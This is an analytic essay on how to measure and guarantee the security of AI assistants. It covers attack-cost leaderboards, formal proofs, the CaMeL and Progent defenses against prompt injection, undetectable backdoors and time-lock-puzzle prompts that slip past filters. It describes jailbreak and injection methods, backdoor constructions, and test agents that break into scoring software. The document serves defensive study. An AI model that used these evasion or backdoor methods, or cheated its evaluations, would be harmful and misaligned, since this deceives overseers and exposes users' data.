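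This leaderboard is the closest anyone has come to measuring AI security on a single scale, and it uses a unit that buyers understand. The gap between the two pairs of models is too wide to be an accident of testing. The leaderboard can't rank Claude against GPT, because neither broke. It also measures jailbreaks, whereas the firm is more worried about prompt injection. The firm's attacker has to deal with whichever assistant the firm has bought, but someone who wants help with a weapon can use whichever of the four models is cheapest to break. The lowest figure on the leaderboard therefore matters most to the public.

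### An attack that somebody else has paid for

Schechter illustrates his measure with a system that costs $1,000 to break and guards $100. A thief would lose money by breaking it unless he could spread the cost over ten or more thefts, as Schechter notes in a footnote. Thieves who attack software can usually spread the cost this way. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith study thieves who use a single vulnerability against many organisations that have installed the same product.

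If an attack costs *D* to develop and *m* to use each time, and the attacker uses it on *N* victims, the cost per victim is

*D*/*N* + *m*

If an attack on an assistant with a thousand corporate customers costs $14,000, that is $14 per customer, plus *m*. If the inventor posts the attack online, everyone else needs only *m*, which for a jailbreak may be the effort of copying and pasting. Anthropic published demonstration code for the HAWK attack, so the next person who wants to break HAWK-256 will not need $100,000.

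The supplier can make an attack expensive again by fixing the flaw it exploits. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. How long an attack stays cheap therefore depends on how soon the company learns of it, which a laboratory measurement of the attack's cost does not include.

One proposal accounts for reuse by grading the attacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum wants to rate each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Ease of deployment corresponds to *m* in the formula. These grades would help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but they couldn't be used to rank models, because a model with no serious jailbreaks on record may have had few people looking for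 them.

### Ranking protection by the attacker it should stop

Governments can spread the cost of their tools over more attacks than thieves can. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites, as an example, an estimate of $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. For a state that already maintains such tools and uses them repeatedly, one more attack costs far less. RAND's report, which studies how AI companies can prevent the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), ranks protection by type of attacker instead of by price.

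RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories of increasing capacity. The middle category includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and the highest consists of the best-resourced state operations. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the corresponding category. To decide what belongs at each level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each category. A safeguard against a given method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use that method. Eight of the methods were feasible only for one or both of the top two categories.

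To choose a level, a company has to say whom it wants to keep out, which a price does not require. If a developer aims for SL3 and a regulator replies that the model needs SL4, both know what they disagree about. But a company reaches a level by installing the listed safeguards, not by withstanding an attack, so Littlewood and colleagues' objection to the Orange Book applies here too. The ranking is also least certain at the highest levels. RAND's 32 interviewees agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and many of those who worked in national security said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

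The firm could ask its suppliers which of RAND's levels they meet, because attackers who stole the model's weights could practise attacks on it without limits or monitoring. The firm would learn little from the answer about how well the assistant resists a malicious e-mail, because RAND included prompt injection only where it leads to running code.

### A budget of $10,000

Another approach is to fix the budget in advance and test whether the system can be broken within it. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest this for test environments, where an agent may break into the scoring software instead of doing the task. Testers would treat an environment as effectively secure if an agent told to cheat had not compromised it after spending $10,000. The researchers call cost a "coarse proxy" for security and say the rule does not guarantee it.

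The rule suits that purpose because the testers know who the attacker is. If an honest agent can do the task for $200 and a cheating agent fails even with $10,000, a high score probably reflects real ability. An outside attacker has no fixed budget and may use a different model.

How much testing a budget buys depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the AI Security Institute's figures for a simulated network attack in which the model processes 100 million tokens. Each attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $10,000 buys about 118 attempts with Opus or 8,400 with DeepSeek, but the models differ in skill, so the prices alone don't show which would be the harder test. The institute has also found that raising the limit on computing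 changes how capable a model appears, so an environment that withstands $10,000 of attacks may not withstand $20,000.

### A network for $168

The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can hack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, the hardest network so far. Unlike an easier network that a model first beat in April 2026, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of the model's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

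The $168 attack was on a company network, so the figure doesn't show what it would cost to break an AI system such as an e-mail assistant. It is also not quite the cost of breaking into a real network, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a set-up error gave the model extra access at the start. A criminal would first have to get past the safeguards. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost at least $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a $14,000 jailbreak could be used to attack a hundred networks, it would add $140 to the cost of each attack.

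Even so, the result is a problem for any measure of security based on cost. A tester using GPT-5.6 Sol would have found no price at which the network could be breached, while a tester using GPT-6.2 Astra would have found a low price for breaching the same network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

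The price of breaking a system will probably keep falling. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's estimate from February 2026 that the length of the security tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have exceeded that trend. Longer tasks don't translate directly into cheaper attacks, but a firm would be unwise to rely on last year's price. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, which makes their own systems more expensive to break.

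### How far a price can serve as a meter

For attackers who want money, the cost of an attack is a more valid measure than a success rate, because they compare what they will spend with what they will gain. It predicts less about someone who attacks out of curiosity or revenge. Littlewood and colleagues listed both as rewards, but neither has an obvious price to compare with the cost of the attack.

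The effort or cost of breaking different systems is easy to compare when one tester attacks them all with the same methods, as FAR.AI did. Results from different testers can't be compared this way, because testers have not agreed how five hours of a government expert's time compares with $300 of automated attacks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge how safeguards compare across models. David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the next generation of tests should measure the effort or cost that an attack requires. Testers who adopt that advice will have to agree on a standard attacker as well as a unit of measurement.

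Cost measures account for adaptive attackers better than fixed tests do, because the attacker can spend the budget on anything, including studying the defence. The figure still depends on the ingenuity of those who tried to break the system. The worst problem is that the price of an attack can collapse even if the product stays the same, whereas a success rate goes out of date when the supplier changes the product. Cryptographers build in a margin of many bits, so that an attack remains unaffordable even if it becomes a thousand times cheaper, but an assistant that costs $14,000 to break has no such margin.

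A supplier can also make its system look more expensive to break than it is. It could offer a million dollars for an attack under rules so narrow that almost nothing qualifies, then advertise that nobody has claimed the reward. An independent tester who chooses the attacks and keeps them secret would prevent this.

The firm can still use prices to rule products out. If a rival would pay $50,000 for the contracts in its mailboxes, and a tester has extracted one from the first assistant for $300, the firm should not connect that assistant to those mailboxes. If the tester spent $14,000 on the second assistant and extracted nothing, the firm knows only that this tester, with the models available that month, would need more than $14,000 to extract a contract.

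## What a proof of security guarantees

However many attacks fail in testing, the next one may still work. A security proof can rule this out for some kinds of attack. It is a mathematical demonstration that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. The proof covers every attack within those assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but no attack outside them.

Suppose the e-mail assistant may write only to addresses on an approved list. Testers could send it 6,000 hostile e-mails and watch where its replies go. Alternatively, a programmer could show that only one instruction in the assistant's code sends mail, and that the code always checks the address against the list before running that instruction. This argument holds whatever the hostile e-mails contain, but it assumes that the processor works as its manual describes and that the attacker can't edit the list.

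Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes a test as an "exists" claim and a proof as a "forall" claim. A bug that a tester finds is real even if the rest of the test was badly designed. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, so one mistake in its definitions can invalidate the whole claim.

### Proofs about ordinary software

To verify software formally, people write a property in a mathematical language and construct a proof that the program satisfies it. A small program, the proof checker, then confirms every step. For decades, this was too laborious for nearly everyone. The usual example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that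 rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

Language models have reduced the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this is one of the best uses for them, because it doesn't matter if they make things up when a checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries, in a project with a company called Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

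Anthropic started with a collection of fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and restated 239 of them as theorems. Each theorem is that the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could only ever try a tiny fraction of them. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

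These theorems have precise limits. Each one models the program as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model in place of the real Linux. Most office computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. (A week later, the security firm Zellic published a proof about a complete x86 program, described in Leip (2026), *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.) The theorem doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls. It also concerns only crashing, so a library that sent the firm's contracts to a competitor and then exited normally would satisfy it.

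Other proofs deal with secrecy directly. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved several properties of the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof checker verifies those lines, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

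One way to check the trusted lines is to see whether the proof fails on code known to be flawed. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that the researchers also tried older versions of Signal with known flaws, and that the method found the flaws and could not verify the code. This is reassuring, because a definition of secrecy loose enough to pass those versions would have been worthless. But the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through things like timing) among the omissions.

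These proofs work because each line of a conventional program has a definite meaning. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can identify which of them keep a contract confidential. But much of an AI product is ordinary code, including, in EchoLeak, the program that opened the outbound link automatically and the rule that let the request through. The firm's suppliers could verify the equivalent parts of their assistants.

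### A guarantee for image classifiers

Some researchers have tried to prove how a trained model itself will behave. One well-known method, randomised smoothing, comes from work on image classifiers, which label pictures. An attacker can often change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) credits Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter with showing in 2019 how smoothing guarantees that pixel changes below a certain size won't change the label.

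The method makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *p*_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no change smaller than R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

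The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula is derived from the worst case for a change of size *r*. The change shifts the cloud of noisy copies by *r*/σ standard deviations. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that this shift can lower *p*_A no further than Φ(1.28 − *r*/σ) and raise *p*_B no higher than Φ(−1.28 + *r*/σ). These bounds are equal when *r*/σ is 1.28, or *r* is 0.64. For any smaller change, the original label remains the most probable. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it works for networks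 far too large to analyse.

A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 steps a screen can show. A sticker in one corner of the picture could easily exceed the limit.

Certificates like this also take computing time, since each answer requires many runs of the classifier. The tester estimates *p*_A from those runs, and the rule of three applies here too. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 95% confident only that *p*_A is above 0.997, which keeps R below about 1.4 at this noise level. Adding more noise raises σ, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise, which lowers *p*_A.

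### Why the method suits language badly

Language models read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it is impossible to add a little noise to a token. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* concludes that researchers must rework the certificates for text, and attempts to do so.

A deeper difficulty is that the size of a change to a text is a poor predictor of its effect. Changing one letter of an address can send a contract to a stranger, and a paraphrase can replace every word of an attack and leave it just as dangerous. An attacker who writes to an e-mail assistant also composes the whole message, so there is no original for it to be close to.

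SmoothLLM, which gave the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. It works well against attacks like GCG, whose computer-optimised strings tend to fail when a few characters change. The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once *k* or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and derives a weaker but more believable guarantee.

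The benefit of a vote among the copies depends on ε. If an attack still works on 20% of altered copies, it wins a majority of 11 copies only about 1.2% of the time. If it works on 60% of them, it wins 75% of the time, so voting makes matters worse. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* bases its values of ε on two known attacks, GCG and PAIR, the second of which uses a language model to reword the request. An attack not yet invented could have any value of ε. The mathematics is sound, but the certificate depends on a sample of attacks, just as a red team's result does.

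*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) aims to widen the theory by analysing smoothing defences as a family. It also offers a defence that works with any language model, including those whose internals are secret, and reports success against both established and adaptive attacks. A buyer should still ask what such a guarantee assumes about the attacker's choice of words. These guarantees also cover only jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

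### Following one request through CaMeL

Another approach is to accept that the model may follow hostile instructions and to prove that it can do little harm if it does. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of having one language model plan and another read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts. Suppose an employee types, "Send Priya the delivery date from the supplier's latest e-mail."

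1. The planning model sees this request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, has the date extracted, looks up Priya's address and sends her the date.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the e-mail. An attacker has hidden an instruction in it to send the contracts folder to an outside address.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail. Even if it obeys the attacker, it can only return a wrong value where the date should be.
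4. The interpreter stores that value with a tag recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policy. Priya may read the date, so the message goes out.

The contracts stay where they are because no step in the program accesses them and the attacker cannot add steps, but Priya may still get the wrong date.

The tags matter more if the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the address given in the supplier's e-mail, because the attacker can now change where the contract goes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses a swapped recipient address as its example of what the interpreter blocks. The interpreter blocks it because the contract's tag lists the permitted readers, and the attacker is not among them.

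The guarantee is that untrusted text can't change the sequence of steps or direct data to anyone the policy excludes. It holds if the interpreter has no bugs, the tags and the policy are right, and the employee's own request is trustworthy. An employee who pastes text from a hostile web page into the request breaks the last condition. The interpreter is a conventional program, so a supplier could verify it with the methods that DeepMind used on Signal.

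*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compiles reported figures on CaMeL's task completion and token use. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the data, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same model undefended. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The firm would therefore lose about one in twelve of the tasks its assistant could otherwise do, and pay nearly three times as much to run it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

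Some tasks fit the design badly whichever model is used. If the employee says "read this e-mail and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", the next action has to depend on untrusted text. CaMeL handles this by asking the employee for approval, but people who get many such requests stop reading them. The guarantee also doesn't cover misleading summaries, because CaMeL controls what the assistant does, not whether what it writes is true.

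CaMeL's designers also found leaks in it. Suppose a program fetches a public web page only if a private e-mail mentions a merger. The program never sends the e-mail anywhere, but the page's owner can tell from the visit that the e-mail mentions a merger. The designers demonstrated a leak of this general type and another that works by making the program stop with an error. A proof can be correct and still miss attacks through such side channels, because the tags follow data that the program copies, and in the merger example the program copies nothing.

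### Separated designs under attack

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have mostly tested such designs on fixed lists of attacks. In their abstract they say this of every such design, which is a little too strong. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that the developers of one system, Progent, had already tried some adaptive attacks on it. Researchers had used much the same kind of testing on the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke.

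Progent checks each action an agent proposes against rules about which tools the agent may use and with which inputs. Unlike CaMeL, it relies on a language model to write the rules and update them as the work proceeds. Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model with an adaptive injection that presented the harmful action as a routine step somebody had already authorised, hoping the model would permit it. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks in each of three applications, and ran the whole experiment three times.

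| Application | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (e-mail and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

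The columns for completed tasks come from runs under the standard attack. Progent clearly helped, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one, possibly because it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise also made the agent less likely to carry out the instruction. They work for a company building its own product on this kind of defence, but they openly acknowledge that one attack on one weak model can establish little.

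The workspace row is the closest to the firm's e-mail assistant, but it gives no evidence that Progent works there, because the attacks failed even without it. With Progent, the agent completed about half as many workspace tasks. Across the study, the defended agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (2026) provides better evidence. It generates injections adapted to each defence and tests them on five models. On GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter blocked every attack in a fixed test but let 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeed. Of the five defences that were almost perfect on that model in the fixed test, only Progent remained effective against the adapted attacks. This supports the idea that limiting actions is a more robust defence than recognising hostile text, but it is still a test result. A proof could establish that Progent enforces its rules, but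 not that a language model has written the right ones.

### Backdoors and prompts that nobody can detect

Mathematicians can also prove that some kinds of assurance are unattainable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a secret way to alter any application slightly, perhaps by changing the last digits of the sum requested, so that the program approves it.

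One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The program looks for a valid signature in the small details of the application and reverses its decision if it finds one. However long the bank tests the program, it would have to forge a signature to find even one application that would be decided differently without the check. However, an engineer who read the code would notice the check.

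Another backdoor survives even a full inspection of the model and its training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, which computes many quantities of the form cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)) from an application *x*, where each *g* is a list of random numbers, and bases its decision on a weighted sum of them. The dishonest company chooses each *g* so that it looks random, but its product with a secret list *k* is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the application then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of each cosine and so reverses the decision. An inspector could distinguish these lists from random ones only by solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. In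 *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software and could not distinguish the tampered models from clean ones with their statistical tests.

The result means that a buyer cannot certify a model as robust merely by examining it. If a training method allows an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest supplier can deliver a model that small, secretly chosen changes to the input will fool, and no efficient inspection will distinguish it from a robust one. Randomised smoothing partly avoids the problem by building a new classifier around the suspect one and certifying the new one instead. Goldwasser and colleagues find that this works only if the buyer knows how large the secret change can be. The buyer could also supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the supplier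 used them. That might suit a bank that orders a model to its own design, but not a firm that buys a finished assistant.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about filters that screen prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but can't be solved without a set amount of computation. The attacker puts a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking message. To do this, the attacker generates the message with a language model, which normally picks each word partly at random, and replaces the random numbers with the puzzle's digits. The target model has time to recover the digits from the words, solve the puzzle and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the target does too little computation to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish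 the message from an innocent one.

If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a slow filter fails, as long as its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Ball and colleagues also prove that some harmful outputs cannot be filtered efficiently.

The theorems show that such models exist, but not that any model on the market is one of them. An ordinary assistant doesn't decode puzzles from the word choices in a marketing e-mail. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a reasonable warning against trusting a filter completely, though the theorems don't imply that filters are useless.

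All of these results depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. The assumptions differ in strength:

| Result | What must be hard |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, any model | Forging a digital signature |
| Backdoor that survives full inspection | Continuous Learning With Errors |
| Fast prompt filters fail | Opening a time-lock puzzle early |
| Prompt filters fail, shared secret key | Reversing a one-way function |

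A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Without such functions, there would be no secure digital signatures and almost none of modern cryptography would work. The first and last rows are therefore the safest. The time-lock puzzle is less safe because its best-known version requires repeated squaring modulo a product of two large primes, and anyone who could factor that product would have a shortcut.

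The attack on HAWK in July 2026 made cryptographers less confident, but it does not overturn any of these theorems. HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from the one behind the backdoor. The attack also only halved the number of bits of security, and a dishonest supplier could respond to a similar advance by choosing larger numbers. To refute the theorems, somebody would have to find a method so fast that larger numbers no longer help. For one-way functions, such a method would also let attackers read the firm's encrypted mail.

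### Writing down what the firm wants

Before anyone can prove a property, somebody has to state it exactly. "Never send data to an unapproved address" is fairly easy. If A is the approved list, the property is that, for every input *x* and every message *m* that the assistant sends in response to *x*,

recipient(*m*) ∈ A

Even here, the guarantee depends on how the formula defines sending a message. An assistant with EchoLeak's weakness could satisfy the formula and still leak data, because the data would leave through a link rather than a message. The firm needs a definition that covers every route by which data can leave, and a proof checker can't detect routes missing from that definition.

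The nearest formal statement of "never be misled" is that the assistant's answer must not depend on anything an attacker writes. A programmer could prove that about an assistant that ignores incoming mail, but the firm needs its assistant to read mail. A weaker statement would let the mail influence the answer only in legitimate ways. Nobody knows how to define "legitimate" mathematically, because it depends on whether the supplier's delivery date is true and on what the employee would have wanted to know. CaMeL applies the strict rule to the assistant's plan but not to the contents of the answer.

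This problem is more prominent now that AI writes proofs easily. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification firm in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Keles compares software to a car. The engine is like a database, with a clear job and a simple interface, but there is no formula for a good seat. An e-mail assistant has parts of both kinds, and the employee mostly deals with the parts that, like the seat, have no formula.

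### The case for guarantees

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from another verification firm, Galois, argues that if AI can automate proofs, developers could prove that whole classes of flaw are absent, and security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next flaw. Supporters of an approach called guaranteed safe AI go further and want an AI system to come with a proof about the effects of its actions. This requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a way to verify that the system stays within them.

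The falling price of attacks is a good argument for proving security, because a proved property still holds as attackers' tools improve. A more capable attacker gains only a better chance of finding a false assumption behind the proof. Kleppmann adds that he would prefer an AI's code to handcrafted code if the AI could prove its code correct.

Guaranteeing the effects of an assistant's actions would require a formal model of the people who read its summaries. Nobody has one, and a proof based on a poor model would give false confidence. Ball and colleagues also object to a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, in which a trustworthy AI that explains the world but pursues no goals watches over a less trustworthy one. Bengio and his colleagues accept that the watcher must be as intelligent as the system it watches, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted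 system at all.

Ball and colleagues' objection applies to a watcher that must judge whether text is harmful, not to one that only compares an address with a list. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. Guarantees are therefore realistic where a designer can reduce the danger to a simple condition on what the system does. For an e-mail assistant, such conditions cover theft by e-mail and deletion of files, which make up a large share of what the firm fears.

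### Certainty about a part

Proofs don't provide a way to rank the two assistants. Suppose the first supplier proves that its assistant can send data only to approved addresses, while the second proves that the library its assistant uses to open attachments never crashes. Both theorems may be true, but they concern different parts, and there is no common scale for comparing them. Counting theorems would be misleading, because a supplier could have a model prove a thousand trivial ones. Keles wants people to stop talking about "formally verified software" and name the proven properties instead. Each proof also covers only one version of the software, so the supplier has to produce a new one when the code changes.

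For the firm, the first supplier's proof is still more useful than its 99% score. The firm could read the definitions, check that they include links and attachments as well as messages, and find out who can edit the approved list. If the answers were satisfactory, its red team could stop trying to get contracts out of that assistant and work on forged deadlines and misleading summaries instead.

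## How security processes and release gates work

The first supplier's proof about outgoing mail gives little assurance if any of its programmers can add an address to the approved list. Somebody has to decide who may edit the list, check that nobody else has edited it, and know what to do if someone has. An organisational security process is a standing arrangement for this kind of work, and the Berryville Institute recommends such processes in the absence of a way to measure security.

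### The parts of a process

*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) compares Google's security assurance to quality assurance in a factory, where inspectors examine both the finished goods and how workers make them. Other security staff design and run the controls, and assurance staff check that they work. Their work includes red teaming, vulnerability management (tracking known flaws until someone fixes them), detecting and responding to incidents, and studying what attackers are currently doing. Testing is therefore part of the process, so a company doesn't have to choose between testing and process.

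Each part of the process needs a named owner. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast, Venables described board meetings where the head of information security presents the company's work on AI security, and the directors then ask the same person about safety, bias, compliance and privacy. Some heads of security welcome the wider job and others resist it. If they resist and nobody else takes the job, nobody is responsible for those risks.

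The owners need an inventory of what they are responsible for. Venables points out that an AI agent depends on files of written instructions called skills, documents it retrieves and memories it has stored, as well as its model. An inventory for the e-mail assistant would list all of these with their versions, along with its tools and permissions. When someone publishes a flaw in a library that opens attachments, the supplier can use the inventory to look up which of its products contain that library. Black Duck (2026) reports that nearly 30% more organisations now produce a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a program's components.

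Threat modelling comes next. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes five classes of attacker. Besides outsiders and dishonest insiders, they include someone who tampers with a plug-in before the supplier installs it and someone who takes over an outside service that the agent trusts. A red team that only sent hostile e-mails would not test for either of these last two.

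After release, the process is mostly monitoring and incident response. Dehghantanha suggests measuring the time from the start of an incident to its containment. Testers can do this in a drill by planting a harmless fault, such as a prompt that sends the agent into an endless loop, and timing how long a person or an automatic switch takes to stop it. The survey also proposes measuring how long it takes to repair half of all vulnerable installations. Both times are much easier to measure than security, because the testers know the start time. But a drill only tests the response to faults that monitoring can detect, and a thief would try to cause a fault that goes undetected.

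### Architectural risk analysis

In an architectural risk analysis, analysts look for flaws in a system's design, ideally before it is built. They draw a diagram of the system's parts and the data that passes between them, and mark each point where something untrusted, such as incoming mail, reaches something trusted. Then they ask how an attacker could misuse each part and rank the risks by likelihood and harm. For each risk, they either change the design or record that somebody has accepted the risk.

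*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) did this for a generic machine-learning system and identified 78 risks. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) followed in 2024 with a list of 81 risks for large language models and picked out ten as the most important. Analysts can start from these lists, but BIML says they must also examine the design of the specific system, even if it is only an application built around someone else's model.

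Part of the analysis can be made numerical. Dehghantanha proposes counting the steps on the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action. In a simple version of the e-mail assistant, that path has three steps: a hostile message reaches the model, the model calls the mail tool, and the tool sends a contract. Requiring an address check on every outgoing message adds a fourth.

The count helps analysts find dangerously short paths, but a step behind a weak filter counts as much as one behind a strong filter. The count can also be wrong if the diagram is incomplete. In EchoLeak, the data left through a link that the display program opened automatically. An analyst who left that link out of the diagram would have found no path through it.

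### What BSIMM records

BSIMM, a survey that McGraw helped to create, shows what these processes look like in companies that write software. Its publisher, Black Duck, describes 12 practices in four domains. Governance covers organising, managing and measuring the security programme. Intelligence covers collecting knowledge that the whole organisation can use. SSDL Touchpoints covers analysing particular pieces of software and how people develop them. Deployment covers the connection with network security and maintenance.

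The latest edition, BSIMM16, divides the practices into 128 activities, according to Black Duck. *Four Software Security Findings* (McGraw, 2015) gives design review of high-risk applications as an example of an activity from an earlier edition. Assessors interview a firm's staff, gather evidence, and record which activities the firm carries out. The firm gets a scorecard that it can compare with other firms' scorecards or its own from a previous year.

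An activity appears in BSIMM because several organisations do it, which shows that it is feasible but not that it prevents breaches. Black Duck stresses that the model is neither a checklist nor a compliance framework. A firm that does fewer activities than its competitors may have fewer risks, or it may have neglected security, and the scorecard alone doesn't show which.

*Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, the 2018 edition, calls the model a "measuring stick for software security", but it measures an organisation's security programme, not the security of its products. The 111 organisations in BSIMM16 have about 91,200 applications, an average of about 820 per scorecard. Two assistants built by the same company would share a score even if one team was careful and the other careless.

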